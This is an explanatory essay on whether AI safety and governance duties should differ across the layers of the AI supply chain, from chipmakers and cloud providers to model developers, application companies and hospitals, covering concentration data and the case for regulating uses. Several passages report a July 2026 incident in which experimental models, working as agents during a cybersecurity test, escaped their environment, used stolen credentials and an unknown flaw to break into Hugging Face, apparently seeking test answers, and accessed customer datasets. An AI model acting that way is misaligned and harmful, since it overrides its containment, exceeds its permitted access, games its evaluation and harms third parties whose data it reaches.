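# Whether AI safety and governance measures should differ across layers of the AI supply chain

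## The layers of the AI supply chain and what treating them differently means

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that supply, build, adapt and use the parts of an AI product. For example, a company that sells a hiring tool has usually rented a model from a second company, which trained it in a third company's data centre on chips from a fourth. A layer is a stage of the chain with its own function. The layers are usually listed as chips, cloud computing, data, foundation models and applications. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that other firms can adapt to many tasks (the EU's term is "general-purpose AI model"). Upstream means closer to the raw inputs, and downstream means closer to the final use.

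US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Deepfake bans, rules on biased hiring software and laws about rogue systems are all called "AI legislation", but they bind quite different organisations in the AI supply chain. Whether safety rules should treat those organisations differently is still disputed.

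### One product, from chip to hospital

Suppose a program condenses a doctor's consultation notes into a paragraph for the patient's record, and the next doctor reads that paragraph instead of the notes. The worry is that the summary could mention a blood test that nobody ran. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) uses nearly the same case, a meeting summariser that invents test results after a conversation between doctor and patient. It argues that anyone relying on such a system should be able to list its "ingredients", as a food manufacturer can.

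Chips are the first layer of the supply chain. Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the processors for advanced AI, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines that print circuits onto silicon. These companies control who gets computing power and how much. They have no reason to know that the end user is a hospital, and they have little say over what runs on a chip once it has shipped.

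Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers containing those chips. The notes software depends on these computers when somebody trains the model and again every time a doctor asks for a summary. Microsoft's 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* explains that the second use needs less specialised equipment. Cloud providers bill by use, so they already measure how much computation each customer consumes. They can also cut a customer off at once.

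Data suppliers collect and label the text the model learns from. Some scrape the web, some run crowdwork platforms, and some, like Scale AI and Mercor, specialise in labelling. Their choice of material matters, and Sheh and Geappen give outdated medical textbooks and medical-themed fiction as examples of bad data. They also point out that a website's operator may not know that its material is in a training set, which makes "data supplier" a difficult role to regulate.

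The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the foundation model. It decides how to train the model, which tests to run before release and which requests the model should refuse. It typically sells access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get an answer back.

The application company builds the notes product on someone else's model. It picks the model, writes the standing instructions, and decides which parts of the patient's record the software may look up. It may also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on medical notes. It can add a check that rejects any summary containing a test result that isn't in the original notes. Nobody further up the chain is in a good position to add that check, because they don't know what the summary is supposed to contain.

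The hospital is the last layer, the deployer, which is an organisation that uses an AI product in its own work. It chooses which wards use the software, whether a doctor must read and sign each summary, and what logs to keep. It may also be a deployer without noticing. Sheh and Geappen describe a tablet for medical records whose routine update adds an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard, so staff fill in records with a model's help without knowing it.

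### Three layers or seven

The simplest way to divide the AI supply chain is into hardware, models and applications. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) borrows a version of this division from internet governance, with an infrastructure layer, a "logical" layer of models and software, and a "social" layer where people and institutions use the results. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the chain into seven stages.

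| Three layers | Curl and Rozenshtein's stage | In the notes example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1. Chip designers and manufacturers | The makers of the processors |
| Hardware | 2. Cloud compute providers | The data centre that trains and runs the model |
| Models (though data cuts across layers) | 3. Data suppliers | The firms that gather and label text |
| Models | 4. AI model developers | The developer of the foundation model |
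| Applications | 5. Application deployers | The application company |
| Applications | 6. Complementary and enabling platforms | An online pharmacy, if the software can place orders |
| Applications | 7. End users | The hospital and its doctors |

Curl and Rozenshtein use "deployer" differently than we do above. Their "application deployers" are application companies, and they would class the hospital, a deployer under our definition, as an end user.

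Sabbah and Uziel's three layers are enough for sorting treaties and international bodies, as they intended, but too few for assigning duties. The application layer includes both the application company, which controls the product's design, and the hospital, which controls whether a human reads the output. If a rule told "the application layer" to prevent invented test results, each could say the other was responsible. The hardware layer has a milder version of this problem, since a chipmaker mostly loses control when it sells the chip, while a cloud provider keeps control for as long as the customer pays.

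Other schemes fall in between, and they differ in more than the number of layers. Narechania's *The AI Technology Stack* has four layers and includes data in the model layer. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) has five, including a separate layer for data tools, and uses them to classify 1,246 firms in 32 economies. Microsoft's 2023 paper also has five, but two of them are acceleration software and APIs, and none is for data. The paper concedes that there is no single right way to draw the stack. The choice hardly matters to an economist counting firms, but it matters to a legislator, because a law with one duty per layer of Microsoft's scheme would put no duty on the company that supplied the outdated textbooks.

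### Why the chain is really a network

All these schemes draw the supply chain as a stack, which suggests that things flow one way. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped organisations instead of layers and found a less orderly structure. They treat the supply chain as a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of organisations and *E* is the set of links among them. A link (*u*, *v*) means that *u* is upstream of *v*, providing something that materially enables *v*'s AI work, such as chips, data or a model. A link with no direction, such as a partnership, appears in *E* as both (*u*, *v*) and (*v*, *u*). They searched the web month by month for news about 36 model providers and used a language model to extract relationships from over 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026. After filtering, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

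Inputs in this network can travel in circles. Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI, builds OpenAI's models into its own products and has invested in the company. Cen and colleagues found documents linking the two in all 48 months of the period. On their definition, neither company is upstream of the other, because "upstream" and "downstream" have no clear meaning where a path leads from an organisation back to itself. ASML supplies the suppliers of model developers, which puts it about as far upstream as a company can be. But in September 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in the French model developer Mistral AI, gained a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, and agreed to explore the use of AI models across its own products and operations, which may also make it a customer.

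The supply chain for the notes software can also loop back on itself. If doctors correct the faulty summaries and the hospital lets the application company train on the corrections, the hospital becomes a data supplier. The software could also become an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and start ordering the blood tests it finds missing. Sabbah and Uziel single out both data and agents as running across the layers and not fitting neatly into any of them.

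Firms also hold several roles at once. Google runs a cloud business, owns a vast store of video data through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and sells the Gemini application. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026) describes the largest AI firms, particularly the American and Chinese ones, as expanding into more layers. A law that sorted companies into "cloud firms" and "model firms" would therefore misclassify the largest ones. Curl and Rozenshtein propose regulating each role, whoever performs it, so Google would have a cloud provider's duties for its cloud and a developer's duties for its models. Microsoft proposed much the same in 2023, writing that actors' responsibilities should depend on their part in managing the technology.

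The layers still follow a rough order despite the loops. Cen and colleagues also computed each organisation's SpringRank, a score for how far upstream it sits that works even when a network contains cycles. Across all supply links, chip and infrastructure companies ranked highest, with TSMC at the top, and buyers such as US federal agencies, Uber and Salesforce ranked near the bottom, roughly as a stack would predict. When the researchers counted only links involving models, other companies took the top places, including Together AI, Amazon and Nvidia. "Upstream" therefore describes a tendency, relative to a particular input, that can fail for any given pair of firms. The map is thinnest at the hospital's end because it relies on public, mostly English-language documents and covers the large model providers most densely.

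### What "differ" and "uniform" can mean

Whether safety measures should differ between layers is at least four separate questions, so two people who disagree about it may be answering different ones.

- Which layers have duties at all? A legislature could bind the application company and the hospital and leave chipmakers alone.
- What do the duties require? A cloud provider might have to verify its customers' identities, a model developer to publish its test results, and a hospital to have a doctor sign each summary.
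- How strict are they? The developer and the application company might both have to test for invented results, the developer on a small public sample and the application company on thousands of real notes. Fines can differ too.
- Who enforces them? A medical regulator could oversee the notes software while a state attorney general pursues the model developer.

A measure is tailored if the answer to any of these questions depends on the layer. A uniform measure applies in the same terms to every layer, but "the same terms" has three readings, which quickly diverge.

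Treating the layers the same could mean giving every organisation the same duty. This works for some duties but not others. Every organisation in the chain could report serious incidents or keep records of its customers, but requiring a doctor to check each organisation's output would be pointless for TSMC, which makes chips.

On another, the required outcome is the same and each party chooses its means: no invented test result may reach a patient's record. A shared outcome almost forces the parties to act differently, because they control different things. Microsoft's 2023 paper gives the example of AI systems that run critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, where the required outcome is human control at all times. It proposes that system developers build in "safety brakes", that operators test and monitor the systems, and that the data centres running them hold a licence and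 provide a second way to intervene if the application's own safeguards fail. (Microsoft sells products at several of these layers, so it had a stake in where the duties landed.) The proposal is both uniform and tailored, because it sets a single outcome and gives each role a different duty.

The remaining reading is that liability is the same across the chain, so a patient harmed by a false summary could sue anyone in it on the same terms. The strongest version is joint and several liability, under which the victim can collect full damages from any one responsible party. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that this may suit outputs that are harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse material. Even then, the law need not prescribe identical precautions, and each party would guard against lawsuits with whatever means it had.

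A regime can be uniform in some respects and tailored in others. A statute could combine uniform liability with tailored duties by letting the patient sue every party on equal terms, while requiring only the application company to test the software and only the hospital to have a doctor sign. Another could combine a uniform duty with tailored strictness by requiring every organisation to file the same incident report, but fining a model developer a million dollars for a missing report and giving a small clinic a warning. Supporters of "uniform rules" and supporters of "tailored rules" could both vote for either statute.

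In American politics, "uniform" AI rules can also mean rules that are the same in every state. The dispute is over federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject, so that companies face one set of rules instead of fifty. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the affected laws as those "related to AI development". On that wording, the draft would have made rules the same across states for one part of the chain, and a state rule about how hospitals use summaries might well have survived. The dispute was still going in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's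 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. Uniformity across states is independent of uniformity across layers, because a national law or a state law could treat the layers either alike or differently.

Setting the states aside, the question is whether an organisation's role in the AI supply chain should determine whether it has a safety duty for a given harm, what that duty requires, how strict it is and who enforces it. If it should, the next question is whether any duty, outcome or liability rule should still be the same for every layer.

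## How risks and benefits differ between layers

A harm can originate in one layer of the AI supply chain, hurt people in another and be easiest to catch in a third. For example, a model summarizing consultation notes might write a plausible sentence about a blood test that nobody ran. The patient could be harmed if the next doctor sees the test listed and doesn't order it. The application company's automatic check or the hospital's doctor could catch the error before then.

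Asking which layer is "risky" mixes up where a harm starts, where it takes effect and who could prevent it. Where a harm starts matters for blame, and where it takes effect determines who needs compensation. But a legislator deciding where to put a duty mainly needs to know who could prevent the harm, because a duty achieves little if the organisation that holds it can't do anything about the problem.

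### Five harms traced through the chain

The table separates origin, effect and prevention for five harms. (Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.)

| Harm | Where it originates | Who bears it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects qualified women | Records of past hiring, or the goal the application company set for the tool | Job applicants | Data supplier, application company, employer |
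| A clinical summary gives the wrong dose | An error by the model, or a faulty link to the patient's record | The patient | Model developer, application company, hospital |
| A model helps with a cyberattack | The model's skill at finding software flaws, and usually an attacker's decision to use it | The organisation under attack | Model developer, application company, cloud provider, the target itself |
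| Someone steals a model's weights | Weak security at the model developer or its cloud provider | The developer, then anyone the thieves harm with the model | Model developer, cloud provider |
| A data centre burdens its neighbours | The operator's choice of site and power supply | People living nearby | Data centre operator, local authorities |

The hiring tool and the clinical summary need different checks, even though both are cases of an application producing faulty outputs. A doctor can spot a wrong dose by reading one summary, but bias in hiring shows up only across many decisions, and the employer is often the only party with all of them. A law that required the employer to be fair would also have to pick a definition of fairness or leave the employer to pick. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of which can't hold at the same time.

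A cyberattack usually involves a deliberate wrongdoer, so layers that could do little about a wrong dose can help. A cloud provider can close the attacker's account, and the target can fix its software beforehand. But who can help depends on the stage of the model's life cycle. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing before release escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents about the incident. No application company had built anything on those models yet, so a rule binding only applications would not have covered it.

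The developer and its cloud provider can guard a model's weights against theft, but once the weights are stolen, there are fewer ways to prevent misuse. The developer can't withdraw access, and the thieves can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The thieves still need computers to run it, so a cloud provider may be able to refuse them service.

The data centre differs from the other layers because its burden is unrelated to any model's output. Cen and colleagues' dataset includes an August 2026 report that the model developer xAI had agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all its temporary turbines by July 2027. Testing a model or putting a warning label on an application would not have affected those turbines.

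Apart from the developer that loses its weights, most of the people and organisations in the third column didn't choose the AI product and don't pay for it. A job applicant, for example, can't choose which hiring software an employer uses. This weakens the hope that customers will discipline careless suppliers at any layer.

### Harms that belong to each layer

Some harms arise from a layer's own work, whatever happens downstream. Curl and Rozenshtein's catalogue of AI harms covers misinformation, bias, privacy, economic harm, security and psychological harm. They deliberately leave out environmental damage and copyright because the catalogue is limited to harms from using AI, not from making it. That limit is sensible for a guide to AI bills, but it makes the upstream layers look less harmful than they are.

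Energy use arises in the hardware layers, where data centre chips draw power whatever they are used for. The American economist Furman (2026) reported in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that US spending on building power facilities, including oil and gas, rose 6% over the past year after adjusting for costs, while other nonresidential construction, excluding data centres, fell 13%. He thinks some of the new power is probably for data centres. The boom also affects people who don't buy AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices had risen for data centres' direct inputs, such as memory chips, which are also used in phones and laptops.

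The other hardware harm is geopolitical dependence. In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the US government allowed the sales, according to a report in Cen and colleagues' dataset. A government that can't count on such permission has reason to build up suppliers at home. Chinese chipmakers now have 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers, according to the trade outlet BTW Media, which credits strong demand and state support following the American restrictions. The United States is also dependent, because its chip designers need a manufacturer in Taiwan, which in turn needs machines from the Netherlands.

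At the data layer, the main harms are to privacy and labour. The facial recognition company Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook, and later settled a privacy lawsuit for $50 million. People lost control of their photographs when Clearview copied them, before police ran any searches. Privacy harms also occur at later layers, for example when users tell a chatbot intimate details or when police use a finished facial recognition tool. Police had used Clearview's nearly a million times by 2023. A "privacy rule for AI" could therefore bind data collectors, chatbot providers or police forces. Labour harms are easier to place, because people who label data and rate answers work for the data suppliers, which set their pay and decide what material they must look at.

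Dangerous capabilities arise at the model layer. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help someone develop a vaccine or a biological weapon, and how much it can do depends largely on how the developer trained it. An application company that wants the model for vaccine work also gets any ability it has to help with weapons. The company can block some requests in its own product, but not in other products built on the same model.

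Risks of error and discrimination arise mostly in applications, because they depend on what a product is used for. Judges have used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk posed by defendants, and critics say it is racially biased. A similar statistical error in a program that recommends films would do little harm. Psychological harm also depends heavily on a product's design. Several lawsuits allege that companion chatbots discouraged teenagers from seeking help from parents or professionals. Another company may use the same underlying model to check invoices, a task in which people don't become attached to it.

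### Where the benefits appear

Chips, computing time, data and models are general inputs, and most of their value comes from what people eventually do with them. Suppliers still earn a great deal. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. At the data layer, the money goes to whoever controls access. Reddit, a discussion site, licenses its users' posts to OpenAI and Google but doesn't pay the users for them. The revenue category that includes those licences brought in $35 million in the quarter Reddit reported in July 2025.

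Building the upstream layers has added less to American GDP than the amount spent on it. Furman puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year. He ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the part of this spending that exceeded the 2015–2022 trend. That part had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it went on imports, which don't count towards GDP. He estimated that the extra spending left GDP about 0.3% higher than it would have been, or about 0.6% higher when the accompanying rise in share prices is included.

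Some of the missing gain has gone to other countries. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) describes imported hardware as a key way the American boom raises exports and growth elsewhere. Furman's number is also uncertain. Trade data suggest that the import share could be above 75%, which would make the effect smaller, but Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model handles supply chains poorly and may understate effects in general. The estimate also covers only spending, so it leaves out anything people produce with AI once the data centres are running, which is the reason for building them.

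Software is the best place to look for that downstream benefit, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. The pattern was similar in four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any.

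The researchers explain this with bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide to release it. Their model combines the output of each stage with human effort at the next, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. That is low, and it means that more code is a poor replacement for more reviewing. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights gives a sense of the size of the effect. If *x* is the amount of code, *h* is human effort and both start at 1, then finished output is

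*y* = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *h* stays at 1, *y* can't rise above 1.26, however large *x* becomes. If AI has already raised *x* to 2.8, which matches the 180% increase in commits, halving *x* would reduce finished output by about 8%, whereas halving *h* would reduce it by about 49%.

Where human attention is the bottleneck, a mild limit on upstream inputs may reduce the output of finished products only slightly, while a downstream rule that uses up reviewers' time may reduce it a lot. A severe upstream limit could also reduce output a lot, since *y* falls to zero if *x* does. The equal weights are only for illustration, and software may not be typical of other work. Demirer and colleagues' data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

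A second drawback of upstream restrictions is their breadth. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that limits on advanced chips constrain medical research and climate modelling just as much as weapons development. A rule on hiring tools, by contrast, puts only the benefits of those tools at risk. Those benefits can be real, because the alternative is a human recruiter who is slower and has biases too.

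The benefits lost to an upstream restriction are also harder to see, since many of them don't exist yet. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity so far appears small. But according to a Federal Reserve note (2026), heavy investment in technologies as general as AI typically comes before measurable productivity gains. If AI follows that pattern, today's figures understate the benefits that a lasting cap on computing power would prevent.

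### How concentrated each layer is

Layers also differ in how many companies a rule would reach. Rules are easier to enforce in a layer with few suppliers, but one supplier's failure there can affect many products. Curl and Rozenshtein give Nvidia 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC about 90% of the manufacture of advanced chips, and ASML 100% of the machines that print the finest circuits. They rely partly on works from 2021 and 2022, so the exact shares may have changed, for example because of China's shift towards its own chips.

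Market shares are harder to find for the other layers. Narechania writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, where switching providers is difficult and costly. He also writes that the market for models tends towards concentration, because a few firms control the training data and computing power, but that the market for applications is thriving. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a source that describes data labelling for the leading developers as a duopoly of Scale AI and Surge AI.

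Cen and colleagues' map allows a rougher comparison on a single scale. It draws on news about 36 model providers that mentions about 9,700 distinct organisations, though the researchers analysed only those that appeared repeatedly. They checked 50 of the recorded relationships by hand and found that 45 were right in every detail and one had an error. They could no longer check the sources for the other four.

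They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's share: HHI = Σ*s*ᵢ². Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, so fewer such companies means a more concentrated layer.

| Part of the chain | Companies on the map | HHI | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
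| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 |

The map has no row for applications, so it can't confirm Narechania's view of them. Its scores are also based on shares of reported relationships, not sales, and the difference is large. If Nvidia has at least 80% of AI chip design, the index for that market is at least 0.8², or 0.64, about twelve times the map's figure for computing and hardware. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue would show more concentration. The ranking of the layers is more useful than the scores, but even the ranking is unreliable for models. The search looked up 36 model providers by name and included other companies only if a page about one of the 36 mentioned them, which alone would make those 36 look dominant.

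The researchers conclude that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026, but their measures conflict. The share of relationships held by the top 10% of organisations rose over the period, despite an early dip. The equivalent number of equal-sized companies also rose, which by itself would mean less concentration. One explanation is that many small firms with only a few links each joined the network, while the group of large firms at the top also grew.

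A few companies are central on almost every measure. Google has the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Nvidia has the widest downstream reach, with 1,817 organisations within two steps of it. To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues divided the network into communities of organisations that deal mainly with each other, then counted each organisation's links to other communities. An organisation with many such links connects much of the network, so its failure would spread widely. In computing and hardware, Nvidia has 165 of these links, while AMD has the second most with 48. No company has a comparable lead in models, where OpenAI has 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168.

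This method finds hubs more reliably than chokepoints. Nvidia can't sell its most advanced chips unless TSMC makes them, and TSMC can't make them without ASML's machines. Yet TSMC ranks only eighth in computing and hardware, with 27 links, and ASML isn't in the top ten. One reason is that the 36 companies in the search included Nvidia but not TSMC or ASML. The other is that TSMC and ASML both sell to few customers, so they have few links to count.

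## The case for regulating uses instead of models

The upstream layers have few companies, which makes rules on them comparatively easy to enforce. Some researchers, investors and companies nevertheless think such rules have the wrong target. They want the law to govern what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants or writing medical notes, and to leave the underlying models mostly alone. Their argument has three premises:

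1. Whether an AI output does harm depends on what someone uses it for.
2. The people closest to that use know the most about it.
3. A rule on the model can't take the use into account, so it blocks good uses or misses bad ones.

If all three are true, safety rules belong on uses.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment, as its main example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is in the file, which the model never receives. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests for such an email comes from a fraudster, and the fraudster's request reads like all the others. The model can refuse all 1,000, which blocks 999 honest users, or grant all 1,000, which helps the fraudster. Refusing a random half would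 block about half of the honest users and still give the fraudster a 50% chance of getting the email. Better training can't fix this, because nothing in the request distinguishes the fraudster from the honest users.

Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help a propagandist. They also argue that most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model could be guaranteed not to help only if it refused all bioengineering work.

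Safety engineers already assess a self-driving car for the road layout, speed limits and weather it will meet, as McDermid, Jia and Habli explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Tests that leave out the setting can create false confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

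### How far the exemption goes

People who accept this argument disagree about how much responsibility it leaves with model companies. Narayanan and Kapoor would still require anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it. They think it's much easier to catch misuse afterwards than to refuse it in advance, partly because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than a single request does.

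An account's history can reveal much more than a single request. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts belongs to a fraudster, and a fraudster is 1.05 times as likely as an honest customer to make each request in an account's history. One request barely changes the starting odds of 1 to 999. But if the requests were independent, 200 of them would multiply the odds by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and the account would then be about 17 times as likely to belong to a fraudster as to an honest customer. Real requests aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but an investigator can also wait for an attack and trace it back to an account.

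This complicates the second premise. The person closest to a phishing attack is the fraudster, who knows what the email is for but won't tell anyone. The company hosting the model is further from the attack but may be the only one willing and able to act on what it knows. The premise works better for accidents and bias, where the hospital or employer knows the setting and has some reason to prevent the harm.

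Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs a fund that starts AI companies, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the technology. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI developers, has also urged lawmakers to target harmful uses and leave model development alone. Technology trade groups made similar arguments against SB 1047, a California bill on advanced models that the governor vetoed in 2024. All of them have a financial interest, since rules on models would raise costs for companies they fund or represent. Ng's comparison is also imperfect, because developers train models to refuse some requests, and manufacturers can't build a similar safeguard into a motor.

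Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) defend a more moderate version in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They would normally regulate what AI does and its consequences, and would base rules on a model's technical properties only as a last resort. They also argue that upstream companies should not escape responsibility for downstream harms, because those companies control the systems they release and many others depend on them.

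### Why rules for single-purpose AI may not carry over

Before ChatGPT, regulators mostly dealt with software that had one job, such as scoring loan applicants or ranking job candidates. Wang and colleagues explain that such software was easier to regulate partly because its developer trained it to predict a particular thing, so testers knew what to measure. They could limit the test to the kinds of input the software would meet, and a second tester with the same data could reproduce the result. The different uses also raised similar worries about fairness, transparency and accountability, so one set of rules could cover hiring, lending and housing.

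A general-purpose model has none of these advantages. Developers first train it on a task such as predicting missing words, which customers don't need done. One customer then uses it to write children's stories, which might contain unsuitable material, while another uses it to draft legal documents, which might contain invented facts or leak client information. Standard tests of general abilities often differ greatly from both tasks. A different prompt or some fine-tuning can also change how the model performs on the same task, so a developer's tests before release may not show how the product will perform when the public uses it.

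A lawmaker who still wants one rule for the model must rely on features that all its uses share, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Wang and colleagues think this produces broad rules that do little. A compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot trained with little computing power and cover a harmless climate model. Rules tied to a technique also encourage workarounds. When the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. These methods still produced crops with commercially useful traits, and the risks may have been as large or larger.

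These are good objections to using a model's size or test score as a stand-in for harm, but they are much weaker against rules on how a developer behaves. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft, for example, doesn't depend on what customers will do with the model and blocks none of their uses. The third premise therefore applies to only some of the rules a legislature could impose on models.

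Regulating uses is also difficult with general-purpose models. A company that commissioned a hiring tool often worked with its developer, and both knew what the tool was for. But a hospital that uses notes software built on a general-purpose model may have no contact with the model's developer. The hospital knows the use best but may know almost nothing about how the model works.

### The layers principle

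Lawyers had a version of this debate about the internet two decades earlier. Solum and Chung (2004), in *The Layers Principle*, argued that lawmakers should preserve the separation between the layers engineers had built into the internet. They counted six layers, with cables and other physical links at the bottom, applications and content at the top, and the protocols that package and route data in between. They also argued that lawmakers should minimise the distance between the layer a rule directly affects and the layer where it is meant to have an effect.

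Solum and Chung give the example of a country that cuts its main internet links to keep out pornography. The cut also blocks baseball scores and scholarly papers, while determined users can still reach pornography by satellite or telephone. The rule is both too broad and too narrow, as the third premise predicts for rules on AI models. Solum and Chung also worried about innovation. The internet's lower layers carry data without regard to its purpose, which made it much cheaper for Tim Berners-Lee to develop the World Wide Web. They argued that rules that cross layers threaten this openness.

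For AI, the principle counts against restricting chips to prevent biased hiring. But it doesn't limit regulation to the top layer. If the problem is that thieves can copy a model's weights, the most direct rule is one on the developer or cloud provider that stores them. Anyone using the principle to exempt models altogether would first have to show that the harm arises in applications.

In *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy*, Yoo (2013) was wary of basing regulation on layers, even for the internet. Layering lets engineers change one part of a network without disturbing the rest, but it also makes the network less efficient by hiding information that other parts could use. Newer developments, such as Wi-Fi routers and security functions inside the network, were already straining the boundaries between layers. Yoo warned that laws based on those layers could lock in existing technology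 and stop the network from evolving.

That warning applies even more strongly to AI, whose layers are less cleanly separated. Internet engineers specified how each layer passes data to the next, so the protocol that moves a packet needs no information about the packet's content. The AI layers mostly describe which company does what, and one company can work at several layers. The layers' products also mix, and Wang and colleagues point out that once a company fine-tunes a model or builds it into an application, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original parts.

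The comparison with cables is also inexact in a way that favours rules on models. Cutting a cable stops all the traffic it carries, but a model processes the content of every request, so its developer can train it to refuse some and answer others. The model still can't detect a purpose that the request doesn't reveal.

### Outputs that are harmful in any context

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They put memorised copyrighted text in the same category, which is more doubtful because US copyright law often considers what the copier uses the text for.

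Sexual images of real people made without their consent are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed them as an exception too, then corrected the essay when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff. Many developers have accepted it, though refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. Wang and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require filters against such images, because anyone can make them cheaply and instantly, and victims struggle to get them removed.

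The difference between nudes and emails is the cost of a wrong refusal. Let *p* be the share of requests of some type that are harmful, *H* the average harm from granting a harmful one, and *B* the average benefit from granting an honest one. If the model can't tell them apart, refusing all of them is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Child sexual abuse material has no honest use, so *B* is zero and refusal is always right. For the phishing emails, *p* is 1 in 1,000, so refusal is right only if the harm from one fraudulent email exceeds the benefit of 999 honest ones. Bioweapons are a difficult case because *p* is probably tiny, *H* could be enormous, and nobody knows either number well.

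Narayanan and Kapoor would count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with a model beyond what they could already do without it. In 2024 they thought this was small for information about pathogens, because it was already online and the hard part was the laboratory work. A better model could change that estimate, so it needs to be repeated for each generation.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense on the model and others on the product or its setting, and that ruling out either entirely doesn't help. The inequality leads to the same conclusion, because it favours refusal for only some types of request.

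### The Hugging Face break-in

Other harms occur before there is any application to regulate. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the models, working as agents, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges the break-in involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

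Rules on applications would not have covered any of this. A defender of use-based rules could fairly reply that testing is also a use, and that OpenAI was the user. But this gives up most of the original position, because "regulating uses" would then include telling developers how to contain and monitor their models, which is much of what supporters of rules on models want.

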